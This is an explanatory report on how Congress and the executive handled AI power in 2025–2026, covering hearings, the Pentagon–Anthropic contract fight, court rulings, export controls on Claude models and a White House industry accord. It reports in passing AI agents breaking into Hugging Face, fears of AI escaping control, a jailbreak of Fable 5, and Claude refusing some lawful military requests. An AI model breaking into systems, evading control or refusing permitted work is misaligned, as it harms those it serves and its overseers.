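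Mark Beall, who runs government affairs for the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told the committee that there were two races. One was the competition with China for commercial and military advantage. The other was the race toward superintelligence, which he described as "humanity against time" because people might lose control of it. Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, built on this. She called the AI race "a race for control and governance" and asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their systems. She also asked whether any country, "including our own", could accidentally create an AI that acted independently of every government. Her worry about authoritarian states was that they might have too little control over their AI. She requested written answers because her time had run out.

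Two other members came closer to the question of domestic power over AI. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, asked who would design the safety tests for high-risk AI. Clark said that companies currently did this with parts of the executive branch, namely a federal testing center and the defense and intelligence agencies, and that it was too early to say whether testing should be compulsory. Ashley Hinson, an Iowa Republican, asked how Anthropic handled conflicts of interest when it helped to shape policy, since some of its senior people had worked in the Biden administration or at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization. Clark replied that the company had the simple goal of winning the race and making technology that people could rely on.

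In the last minutes of the hearing, Khanna asked for ideas about jobs, and Beall answered with a warning about domestic power. He said he feared a future in which people were not just unemployed but unemployable. From his reading of history, he thought the industry's talk of universal basic income and a digital utopia led to one place, "and that place is the gulag". He did not spell out the argument, but presumably people have no bargaining power if nobody needs their work and their income depends on whoever runs the machines. Khanna thanked him, and Moolenaar closed the hearing.

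Fourteen members spoke that morning. Eleven named China or its Communist Party, four talked about AI escaping human control, three about jobs and two about harm to children. None discussed abuse of AI by an American president, and nobody used the word "coup", although Forethought had published *AI-Enabled Coups* two months earlier. The committee was set up to deal with China, so these counts are weak evidence about Congress as a whole. *Washington is waking up to AGI*, in the newsletter Transformer, still credited members with an understanding of the technology that would have been unthinkable a few months before.

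### American power, meaning the country's

Two House Oversight subcommittees held a roundtable called "Artificial Intelligence and American Power" on 16 April 2026. The title referred to US power over other countries. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican and former software engineer who chaired one of the subcommittees, said in his prepared remarks that whichever country dominates AI will largely decide the rules others must follow (House Oversight Committee, *Burlison Opens Roundtable on Artificial Intelligence and American Prosperity*, 2026).

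Burlison fears regulators more than companies. He said that red tape does not make AI safer and only slows American firms down while their rivals "sprint ahead", and he praised President Trump for revoking his predecessor's rules. He treated the companies' strength as part of the country's, so he did not address whether a few companies could safely hold a great deal of power.

Views like his can change when a specific danger becomes vivid. At the 2025 hearing, Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, said America could win if the government would "get out of the way" of its innovators. Thirteen months later, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, he and Ted Lieu were sponsoring the AI Kill Switch Act.

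None of the roundtable's seven guests worked for a company that builds frontier models. They included representatives of John Deere, the National Association of Manufacturers and a manufacturing start-up. Robert Atkinson, president of a technology think tank, stressed productivity. According to ITIF's *Comments to House Oversight Regarding AI and American Power* (2026), the economy would be 22 percent larger by 2045 if productivity grew one percentage point a year faster than expected.

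Several members were more pessimistic. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether the AI race meant "engineering our own destruction", according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), a news report on the website of the Office of Rep. Dave Min. Atkinson said he did not think AI would kill us, but he wanted the government to fund safety research seriously. Min, a California Democrat, feared "a revolution" if Congress failed to prepare for AI's effects. Maxwell Frost of Florida, the ranking Democrat, had no faith that Congress would set sensible limits in time.

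The law professor Spencer Overton gave the most direct answer on who should be in charge. He told the members that their constituents had voted for them and so were looking for them, "not for companies", to provide protection.

John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, worried that an AI system might stop American forces from taking lethal action on moral grounds. Supporters of law-following AI want military systems to be able to refuse illegal orders, which is close to what McGuire fears. The two positions can be reconciled if the system refuses only what the law clearly forbids and otherwise leaves moral judgments to its commanders.

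### The owners, and their friends in government

Hawley complained in 2023 that too few companies controlled AI. Sanders went further in his Guardian article *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now*, asking who should be in charge of "the transformation into an AI world". He named Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos, Bill Gates, Mark Zuckerberg and Peter Thiel, and asked whether Americans were comfortable with such men shaping the future without democratic oversight. More competition might fix the problem Hawley described, but it would not satisfy Sanders, because twenty AI companies with twenty billionaire owners would still leave the public without a say.

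Sanders also asked how a democracy could survive if the owners of AI could see every call, email and search. He quoted Larry Ellison, the founder of Oracle, predicting that citizens would behave well because they would be constantly recorded. Sanders pointed out that leaders hesitate to go to war partly because voters dislike casualties, a restraint that robot soldiers would weaken. This concern resembles the worry about soldiers who cannot refuse orders, but the check that would be lost is voters' grief, and it applies to wars abroad.

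At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 11 June 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren said that tech giants were "concentrating ownership over powerful technologies" and trying to rewrite the rules that govern them. She alleged that a corrupt Trump administration was giving them whatever they wanted. Her main example was the chipmaker Nvidia, which had donated $1 million to Trump's inauguration and was lobbying to sell advanced chips to China. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had declined her invitation to testify, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *At AI Hearing, Warren Probes Witnesses on National Security* (2026).

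A donation followed by a favorable policy does not prove that one caused the other, and the administration has also defended chip exports on policy grounds. But if Warren is even partly right, a new regulator who answers to the president would be a weak remedy. Two of her proposals, a tax on AI to pay for education and jobs and a statutory ban on exporting advanced AI chips to China, would leave less to an official's discretion.

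By September 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, members of Congress were arguing about whether anyone should be allowed to build superintelligence. Casar and Sanders proposed a ban that month. Casar feared both that the wrong people would control AI and that AI would go rogue. A ban would appeal to people who trust neither the companies nor the president, since nobody would control superintelligence. It would not entirely remove the problem of concentrated power, because the department enforcing it would report to the president.

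### Members who worry about the executive

The members who have done most to limit the executive's use of AI, including the Democratic senators Adam Schiff, Elissa Slotkin and Kirsten Gillibrand, have focused on the armed forces. At the April roundtable, Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, raised the administration's use of AI in the war with Iran.

These are worries about how the executive uses AI, but they differ from Forethought's worry about AI that would carry out a president's illegal orders.

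Members might prefer to talk about companies or China rather than a presidential coup for fairly ordinary reasons. The companies are already large and visible, and both parties can criticize Beijing. Members of the president's party who warn about a presidential coup insult their own leader. Opposition members who do so risk seeming to talk only about one president's character, although the danger would outlast any one president.

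### The people who bring the question to Congress

Witnesses strongly influence which fears members discuss. Tokuda's question about independent AI began with Beall's testimony. Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, said at the same hearing that the witnesses' testimony had probably "scared the hell out of" many members. Sanders held a public discussion with Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, and repeated Hinton's warning that it was only a matter of time before AI became smarter than people. None of the three witnesses in June 2025 discussed abuse of AI by the American executive, which may help explain why the members did not either. A witness can also raise the subject without members taking it up, as Bengio did in 2023.

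Beall spoke at both the 2025 hearing and the 2026 roundtable, and Anthropic supplied a witness in both 2023 and 2025. Anthropic's evidence was useful because few people outside the AI companies know as much about their models, but Anthropic also has a commercial interest in what Congress decides. Clark asked for tight controls on chip exports to China and faster government adoption of AI, both of which would probably help Anthropic. He may well be right on the merits, but it is awkward for legislators to rely mainly on AI companies to learn about concentrated corporate power.

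Campaign groups on the other side have money too. In the week of the June 2025 hearing, Transformer reported that the Meta-funded American Edge Project was spending at least $1 million on ads supporting a pause in state AI regulation.

### How common is the worry?

Nobody appears to have counted how often members of Congress name concentrated power as their concern about AI, compared with China, jobs, children or loss of control. "What Washington Says About AGI", an informal online survey, comes closest. It used one AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to search the web for every member's public statements about AI, and another, GPT-4o, to score those statements on how seriously the member takes AGI, how much they worry about threats to humanity's existence, and how much they focus on competition with China.

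The search found no substantial quotations from 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress. Among the rest, the author saw no partisan split over AGI and judged that roughly 20 members take it seriously. The members most worried about human extinction were mostly Democrats, and the most conservative members were more likely to talk only about China. In one quotation that comes close to the subject of concentrated power, Slotkin said after a tour that AI raised some of the same questions as nuclear weapons, including who should use them and under what rules.

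The author called the scores noisy and subjective, and checked only some of them. Wording the instructions to GPT-4o differently might have moved many members up or down. Public statements are also an unreliable guide to what politicians believe, and a member without quotations may never have had a reason to speak. The survey counts Tokuda as taking AGI seriously on the basis of very few statements, and the one it quotes is her question from the June 2025 hearing. Blumenthal's quotation comes from the July 2023 hearing. The survey therefore partly measures who sits on a committee that has held a hearing about AI.

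The survey did not score concern about concentrated power, so it cannot show whether that concern is rare or merely scattered. A better study would take a fixed set of floor speeches, hearings and press releases, have people code a sample by hand, and record whom each member fears. Without that last detail, the study would group Hawley, who feared control by Google, with Moolenaar, who was worried about Beijing, under "Who controls AI?"

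## What did Congress do when the Pentagon and Anthropic fought over limits on military AI?

In February 2026 the Defense Department told Anthropic to drop its limits on how the military could use Claude. The company refused, and the department blacklisted it. Members of Congress, who had rarely discussed how an American government might misuse AI, now had a concrete case. Several wrote letters or complained to reporters. A House committee voted down an amendment that would have protected companies in Anthropic's position. A Senate committee put rules on autonomous weapons into the annual defense bill, but those rules had not become law by late November.

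### Two limits in a contract

The military began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy for government customers. That September the Pentagon insisted on being allowed "all lawful uses" of it. Anthropic says it then gave up all but two restrictions, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, which summarizes one of the company's court filings.

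One limit concerned weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved. Anthropic said current models were not reliable enough for this and would endanger soldiers and civilians. The Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026) describes the other limit as concerning mass surveillance of Americans, particularly through location and financial records. An AI system could search the records of millions of people at once. The government can often buy such records legally from data brokers, so a promise to obey the law would not have met Anthropic's concern.

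The military reportedly used Claude in the operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic's questions about the military's use of Claude made officials fear that the company might object to some missions and try to limit them, according to the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

### The ultimatum

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until 5:01 p.m. on Friday 27 February to let the military use Claude as it saw fit. Otherwise he would declare the company a supply-chain risk, which would keep it out of defense work. Axios' *Congress rips Pentagon over "sophomoric" Anthropic fight* reported that the Pentagon might also invoke the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to adapt its model to the military's needs. The act lets a president make companies accept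 and prioritize contracts needed for national defense. The government's authority under the act to make a company change its product is much less clear than its authority to get an existing product ahead of other customers.

The two threats were also hard to reconcile, because the Defense Production Act is for things the military cannot do without, while a supply-chain designation is for things too risky to have in its systems.

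Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, with six months to phase them out. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours. On 4 March Hegseth sent Anthropic formal notices under two supply-chain laws, and the company challenged them in separate courts.

### What the supply-chain laws allow

The first law, section 3252 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from contracts for national security systems. The secretary can also tell other contractors not to use that supplier as a subcontractor on those systems. He must first determine in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and he must notify congressional committees.

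Using this law against Anthropic was contentious even before Hegseth did it. Rozenshtein (2026), in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*, pointed out that Congress designed the supply-chain laws to stop foreign adversaries from secretly tampering with defense technology. Anthropic is an American company that had stated its restrictions openly. The Pentagon also had a fairly obvious and less intrusive option, which was to buy a different model.

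The second law, section 4713 of title 41, has broader wording, and this turned out to matter a great deal.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who might cause the harm | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, or otherwise manipulate it |
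| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling on Anthropic | Designation unlawful, August 2026 | Designation lawful by 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

In August, after issuing an injunction in March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the designation under section 3252. She found that the department had violated the company's right to free speech.

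The D.C. Circuit, however, sided with the Pentagon on section 4713. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude not to perform tasks the department considered necessary and allowed by contract. The judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but the question under this law was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). They also said they had "no quarrel" with the San Francisco ruling, so in their view both decisions could be right.

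The majority took "manipulate" to mean roughly "arrange, operate, or control". Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought this stretched the word beyond what Congress intended, according to PJ Media's *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). As the losing party, Anthropic has an interest in describing the ruling this way, but most companies that sell software as a service keep control over what it does, so the majority's reading could cover many of them.

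On 18 November, the government asked the D.C. Circuit to deny Anthropic a rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) expects the full court to take the case because the circuit has reversed three major rulings that favored the executive since 2018, though three cases are few to base a forecast on. For now, the Pentagon may keep removing Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in defense work. The D.C. ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government.

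### Letters and complaints

In the week of the ultimatum, most objections came from Democrats. Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona said the department was trying to strong-arm Anthropic into handing over tools "to surveil U.S. citizens", which he called unconstitutional. Senator Gary Peters of Michigan accused the administration of trying to break a contract it had signed. Senator Thom Tillis of North Carolina, a Republican who was not running for re-election, told Axios that the public quarrel was "sophomoric" and that Congress needed to weigh in if a tool could lead to mass surveillance.

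Roger Wicker, the Mississippi Republican who chairs the Senate Armed Services Committee, was calmer. He expected the two sides to settle, and said that if Anthropic did not want the business, "there are other sources". He treated the dispute as an ordinary purchase that might fall through, which was fair for the contract but not for the threat to blacklist the company.

Representative George Whitesides, a California Democrat, wrote to Hegseth on the day of the deadline and asked him to pause. Whitesides (2026) argued that if the department needed more legal authority, it should ask Congress for it instead of resorting to "brinkmanship with a single vendor". Trump issued his order against Anthropic the same day.

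Another letter urged congressional committees to use their own powers, according to Axios' *Exclusive: Congress urged to probe Pentagon-Anthropic clash* (2026). Republicans controlled the committees, but the letter asked them to summon Hegseth, request documents from the Pentagon and four AI companies, and require regular reports on AI in classified systems. It said the public should not need a private company as "the last line of defense" for its constitutional rights.

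In a report of 31 July, the Congressional Research Service said Congress could increase its oversight, pass new legislation, or let the courts resolve the disputes first, according to MeriTalk. Waiting is the easiest choice, and the courts ruled within two months. But judges could only decide what two existing procurement laws allow, not whether the military should be able to run AI surveillance on purchased data.

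### The amendment that failed in committee

Congress's first vote on the dispute came quickly because the House Financial Services Committee was already scheduled to mark up a bill to renew the Defense Production Act on 4 March, the day Hegseth sent his formal notices. Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who represents much of Silicon Valley, proposed an amendment to stop federal agencies from retaliating against developers of high-risk technologies for putting safeguards on their products.

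In his speech, included in his office's *Rep. Sam Liccardo Forces Vote on Pentagon's Misguided AI Posture* (2026), Liccardo accepted that the government may ignore a supplier's advice or choose another company, but he objected to punishing the supplier. He said the Pentagon was promising to follow the law when "there is no law", because the law was years behind the technology. He also reminded members that in 1952 the Supreme Court had stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War.

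The committee rejected the amendment by 16 votes to 25, and his office says the vote was along party lines. Nextgov's *House amendment responding to Pentagon-Anthropic conflict fails committee vote* (2026) reports why two Republicans opposed it. Warren Davidson of Ohio, the bill's sponsor, said the amendment was out of place in a normally bipartisan bill and that Congress had not yet worked out what to do about AI. French Hill of Arkansas, the chairman, said the act was for managing scarcity and warned against "undercutting all government authority". He added that someone will always object to some uses of defense purchases, and that this does not make the government's behavior retaliatory.

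Hill's last point is a real problem for the amendment. If the Pentagon drops a supplier because its product has limits, the supplier will call that retaliation and the Pentagon will call it purchasing. The D.C. Circuit later accepted the Pentagon's description, finding that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing the contract terms, not for publicly advocating AI safety. Liccardo's amendment would have protected the refusal itself, so courts would still have had to decide whether the Pentagon was punishing a company or only declining to buy its product. A ban on excluding the company from other customers' work would have been easier to enforce than a ban on all retaliation.

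Davidson's point about where the amendment belonged is weaker, because the bill concerned the Defense Production Act, which Hegseth had threatened to use against Anthropic only days earlier.

The committee then approved the whole bill by 41 votes to 0, so the Democrats who lost on the amendment still supported the bill. One reason may be that it already restricted the power Hegseth had threatened to use. Liccardo praised the bill for limiting Title I of the Defense Production Act, which lets the president put defense orders first, to declared national emergencies. This limit helps only if presidents declare emergencies sparingly. The committee formally reported the bill to the House on 15 April, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*. Davidson's *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) also proposed adding it to the annual defense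 bill.

### Weapons rules in the defense bill

Democratic senators also tried to write the disputed limits into law. Slotkin blamed Congress for the fight, saying it had never set clear limits on AI in lethal weapons. Her AI Guardrails Act and Adam Schiff's HALO Act would both require human control over AI weapons. Kelly had a bill with Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat. On 2 June, Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a bill that would ban using AI for targeting nuclear weapons.

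The proposal that got furthest came from Senators Jack Reed of Rhode Island, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, and Chris Coons of Delaware, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee that funds the Pentagon. They introduced their bill on 8 June, and within days the Armed Services Committee's Republican majority had accepted most of it into the Senate's draft of the annual defense bill, the 2027 NDAA. The draft also includes large parts of the Kelly-Subramanyam bill, according to the Arms Control Association.

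The Senate draft does several things:

- People must be able to supervise an autonomous weapon, intervene and shut it down, and the weapon must keep records of how it selected its targets.
- The Pentagon's existing review process for such weapons becomes law, with added standards for testing.
- The Pentagon must keep a record of failures, unintended behavior and near misses.
- AI may not make the decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The draft leaves out Gillibrand's ban on AI for nuclear targeting.

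The draft's central requirement, "appropriate levels of human judgment", comes from the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons and has never been clearly defined. An official could argue that a person exercises appropriate judgment by approving an area and a time within which the machine picks every target. Slotkin's requirement that a human authorize any killing is stricter, although much of its effect would depend on whether one authorization could cover many deaths. The Senate draft also directs the department to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI. It therefore does not ban the fully autonomous weapons that Anthropic refused to support.

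Even so, writing the review process into law would restrict the executive, and officials may well want to change the rules. At a hearing on 19 May, Senator Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, said the budget request for one autonomous-weapons group would rise from $225 million to $55 billion, and asked whether the rules were keeping pace. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said the directive "absolutely needs updating", partly because of lessons from the war with Iran, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon's $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. Testing may also be a weak point, because the draft gives more work to a Pentagon testing office whose budget the administration proposed to cut by two-thirds.

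The draft is less specific about domestic surveillance than the other Democratic senators' proposals. That gap matters because a president is more likely to use surveillance than drones against opponents at home. The draft's weapons rules also would not stop an official from blacklisting the next supplier that refuses.

The House version focuses more on management. It would create a program to report and fix problems with military AI, and the committee's text included a framework for quickly approving and deploying new AI models, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*. Faster approval would help the Pentagon replace a supplier like Anthropic, but it would not determine what the replacement may do.

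The House passed its bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206. In the Senate, an attempt to begin debate had failed on 14 July, with 50 votes in favor of the 60 it needed and 46 against. The minority leader, Chuck Schumer, objected to Trump's military actions involving Iran and to the bill's overall funding, as MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports. Negotiators were still working on a final text in November. The AI provisions had Republican support in committee, but they could still fail with the rest of the bill.

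### Should elected officials decide?

The Pentagon argues that elected leaders and the officials they appoint should decide how the military uses its equipment, within the law. Voters can't remove Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the way they can remove a president. As Rozenshtein puts it, nobody would want Lockheed Martin to sell the military an F-35 and then tell it which missions the plane could fly.

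This argument is stronger for AI than for a fighter jet in one respect, because a model trained to refuse some tasks may also refuse a lawful task that looks similar. According to PJ Media, the appeals court record describes Claude refusing some requests that involved threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages about violence. Anthropic made a special version, Claude Gov, to handle more of this work. But a commander cannot renegotiate a usage policy in the middle of an operation, and a plan that depends on the model could fail and get people killed. The New American quotes Michael as saying he needed a supplier that would not "wig out in the middle".

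The argument supports some action beyond canceling the contract. If another contractor built Claude into a targeting system, the Pentagon would still face Anthropic's restrictions, so it had a reason to keep Claude out of its contractors' defense work. The principle would also protect later presidents of either party. Rozenshtein, who is critical of the administration, thinks a future president should be able to drop xAI if the company refused to support civil rights enforcement.

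Michael also denied wanting the surveillance powers that Anthropic feared. He said the Pentagon was "not the FBI" and called the accusation crazy, according to *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026).

These are good reasons for the Pentagon not to depend on Claude, but they do not justify ordering agencies with no role in combat to stop using it, or threatening to force Anthropic to change its model. Allowing "all lawful uses" also assumes that the law already contains sensible limits, yet much surveillance law dates from before AI made mass monitoring practical. If Michael was right that the Pentagon did not want to spy on Americans, accepting that limit should have had little effect on its work. He could reply that a vague contract term might block legitimate intelligence work, which is a fair concern about the wording.

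### Can a company's refusal protect the public?

Companies can normally choose their customers and their terms of sale. Anthropic also knew more than the Pentagon about how often Claude makes mistakes, so its warning about weapons deserved attention even from people who think the military should make the final decision.

The refusal did little to check the government, though. The Congressional Research Service notes that by 1 May the Pentagon had reportedly agreed to use Grok, Gemini and models from six other companies in classified systems. A refusal works only if other suppliers also refuse or the product is much better than theirs. Claude was good enough that officials worried about losing it, which gave Anthropic some bargaining power, but evidently not enough.

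OpenAI tried to set limits through its contract, which it said ruled out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. The company said it could end the contract if the government broke the terms, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*. To do that, OpenAI would first have to discover the violation, possibly inside a classified system that it could not inspect. It would then risk the same treatment as Anthropic. The D.C. Circuit's ruling, if it stands, increases that risk.

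### Would a rule from Congress work better?

Slotkin, Whitesides and Rozenshtein all want Congress to set the limits. A statute would apply to every supplier and every president. Rozenshtein suggests it could specify which AI systems the military may buy, and what companies must or must not build into the systems they sell to the government. More narrowly, Congress could amend section 4713 to say whether a restriction that a supplier openly writes into a contract counts as manipulation. That would settle the main legal question in the D.C. Circuit case without requiring agreement about autonomous weapons.

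People who side with Anthropic may not like the rules Congress writes. The only military AI rules that won Republican support in a Senate committee encourage autonomous weapons and contain relatively little about surveillance. Davidson was right that Congress had not yet figured AI out, though that was an odd reason to reject an amendment. A slow legislature may also write rules for outdated technology, and the executive branch would still interpret them, often in secret.

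Even so, leaving the matter to a defense secretary and a chief executive gave the public no say. In January, Reed is in line to chair the Senate Armed Services Committee and Adam Smith of Washington its House counterpart, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reports that Democrats have promised intense oversight of Pentagon contracting, and they will have the subpoena power they lacked in February. With at least 55 Senate seats, they will still need Republican votes to pass most bills, and Trump can veto a limit on his own use of AI.

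## What has the White House done about advanced AI without new laws, and how has Congress answered?

President Trump can sometimes decide who may use advanced AI without a new law, because older laws already give his departments broad powers. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export law to make Anthropic withdraw two models. Export law also lets the department decide which Chinese companies may buy advanced American chips. Trump acted against state AI laws by executive order in December 2025, and the White House made a voluntary agreement with six technology companies in September 2026. Members of Congress objected to much of this, but they have come close to passing a law only on chips.

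### A voluntary review, then an order

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary review of frontier models. Developers could give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who would get it early. The White House had planned a 90-day window but shortened it after industry leaders argued that it would slow American companies relative to China, according to the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. The order explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed it, as did Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, though he had some criticism (Fortune, 2026).

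Ten days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic about two new versions of Claude, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable is a version of Mythos that Anthropic had blocked from doing cybersecurity tasks, and it had been on sale for three days. Lutnick told the company it now needed a license before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*.

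The letter, an order about foreigners, arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, and some of its own employees were foreign nationals, so it switched both models off for everyone, including American customers.

Officials were apparently worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially involved asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, and that other public models could find the same flaws. Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down, and outsiders could not check its account because the government had not published its reasons.

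The controls lasted 18 days. On 26 June Lutnick let some approved American organizations use Mythos 5, and on 30 June he lifted the restrictions on both models. In return Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, to report malicious activity to the government, and to cooperate on protocols for these models and for future ones, which the order had not covered. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls, as Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

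Under the executive order of 2 June, no model was supposed to need approval, but Lutnick announced that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". His post is quoted in Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*.

### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which tells a company privately that it needs a license for particular exports. Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies that sell chips and chip-making equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls this letter's breadth unprecedented.

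He cited two provisions. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Commerce's regulations also let it require a license when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia. It is hard to see how a rule about particular countries supports a ban on every foreigner. The law firm Mayer Brown notes in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* that a customer that sued over the order had employees in Canada.

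Letting people abroad use a model also may not count as an export. A customer in Toronto sends a question over the internet and gets an answer, but never receives the model's weights. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce published opinions that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Congress has been considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department power over remote access. Its sponsors presumably thought the department lacked that power.

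Commerce's best reply would probably be that access allows distillation, in which someone asks a model an enormous number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Distillation does leak some of the technology. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points to a close parallel in the regulations. Companies may show foreigners in the United States a program's object code, the form that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can, with a lot of work, recover the source code from it. If showing someone object code does not count as an export, it is unclear why giving them access to a model they could distill should.

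A court may never rule on the controls. Anthropic complied with them and negotiated. The customer sued on 23 June, but Lutnick lifted the controls a week later, so the government can argue that there is nothing left to stop.

### What Congress said in June and July

Members of Congress learned about the order from the news. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican whose Senate committee handles AI policy, said the following Monday that nobody had briefed him on the details, according to Simple News Channel's *White House's Anthropic move jolts Congress back into the AI debate*.

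Warner asked why, if even this administration saw a security risk, companies could release such models "without testing". Anthropic says the government helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before its launch, so Warner's complaint is stronger as an objection to testing being optional than as a claim that none took place. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, said he would support a bill for mandatory reviews. Elizabeth Warren said that if Trump thought Anthropic needed export controls, he should also put them on the chips that would let China build its own version.

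Republicans were less sure what they wanted. John Curtis of Utah thought everyone was coming to accept some government oversight but was "still struggling with what that is". Todd Young of Indiana did not want to rely on private companies' judgment when the risk could be catastrophic. He said the episode could "conceivably" lead to a bipartisan bill on reviewing new models.

Some of these members wanted the government to have more power over models, while others objected to how it had used its existing authority. Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, accused the administration of "picking winners and losers". Lori Trahan, the Democratic co-author of the FRONTIER Act, said decisions this important should not depend on one directive sent late on a Friday. Anthropic's position was similar. It thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process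 set out in a statute.

In July, the House Foreign Affairs Committee questioned Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of Commerce that handles export controls. He said other departments had not reviewed the letter and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). An ordinary export license application goes to the State, Defense and Energy departments for review. Commerce therefore faced fewer checks when it restricted two models worldwide than it does when it considers an ordinary export license.

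Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House about the models' guardrails. Kessler would not confirm the report. He said the decision was based on the government's evaluation of the risk and "wasn't based on a phone call", and pointed to Commerce's AI testing center as the body that makes such assessments.

Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked how the government could make the next developer come forward if it did not volunteer. Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they ignored the June executive order. Because of that threat, the review is not very voluntary. OpenAI had already limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the process was not quite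 optimal.

Gregory Meeks of New York, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that officials increasingly made policy through private letters instead of rules that apply equally to everyone. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should scrutinize the bureau's policies rather than fund more enforcement. Kessler's bureau wanted to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million, which gave Congress some leverage. Congress could, for example, have made part of the money depend on the bureau sending it the reasons for every letter restricting an AI model.

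### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which fits on one page. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes its terms. Each company promised to:

- monitor what its models can do and how they behave, during training and in use, and keep them from hacking into other systems;
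- give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work;
- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess them;
- put an independent committee of its board in charge of receiving the reports and getting problems fixed.

The president needed no legal authority for the accord because it is not legally binding. It does not establish a government-appointed auditor or a common testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, and the companies will meet among themselves to develop standards. Supervision therefore falls to the companies' own directors. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes, so he can replace directors who displease him.

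In June the government kept a model off the market until the Commerce Department was satisfied with it. The White House has now apparently taken the opposite approach, the law firm Crowell & Moring observes in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*.

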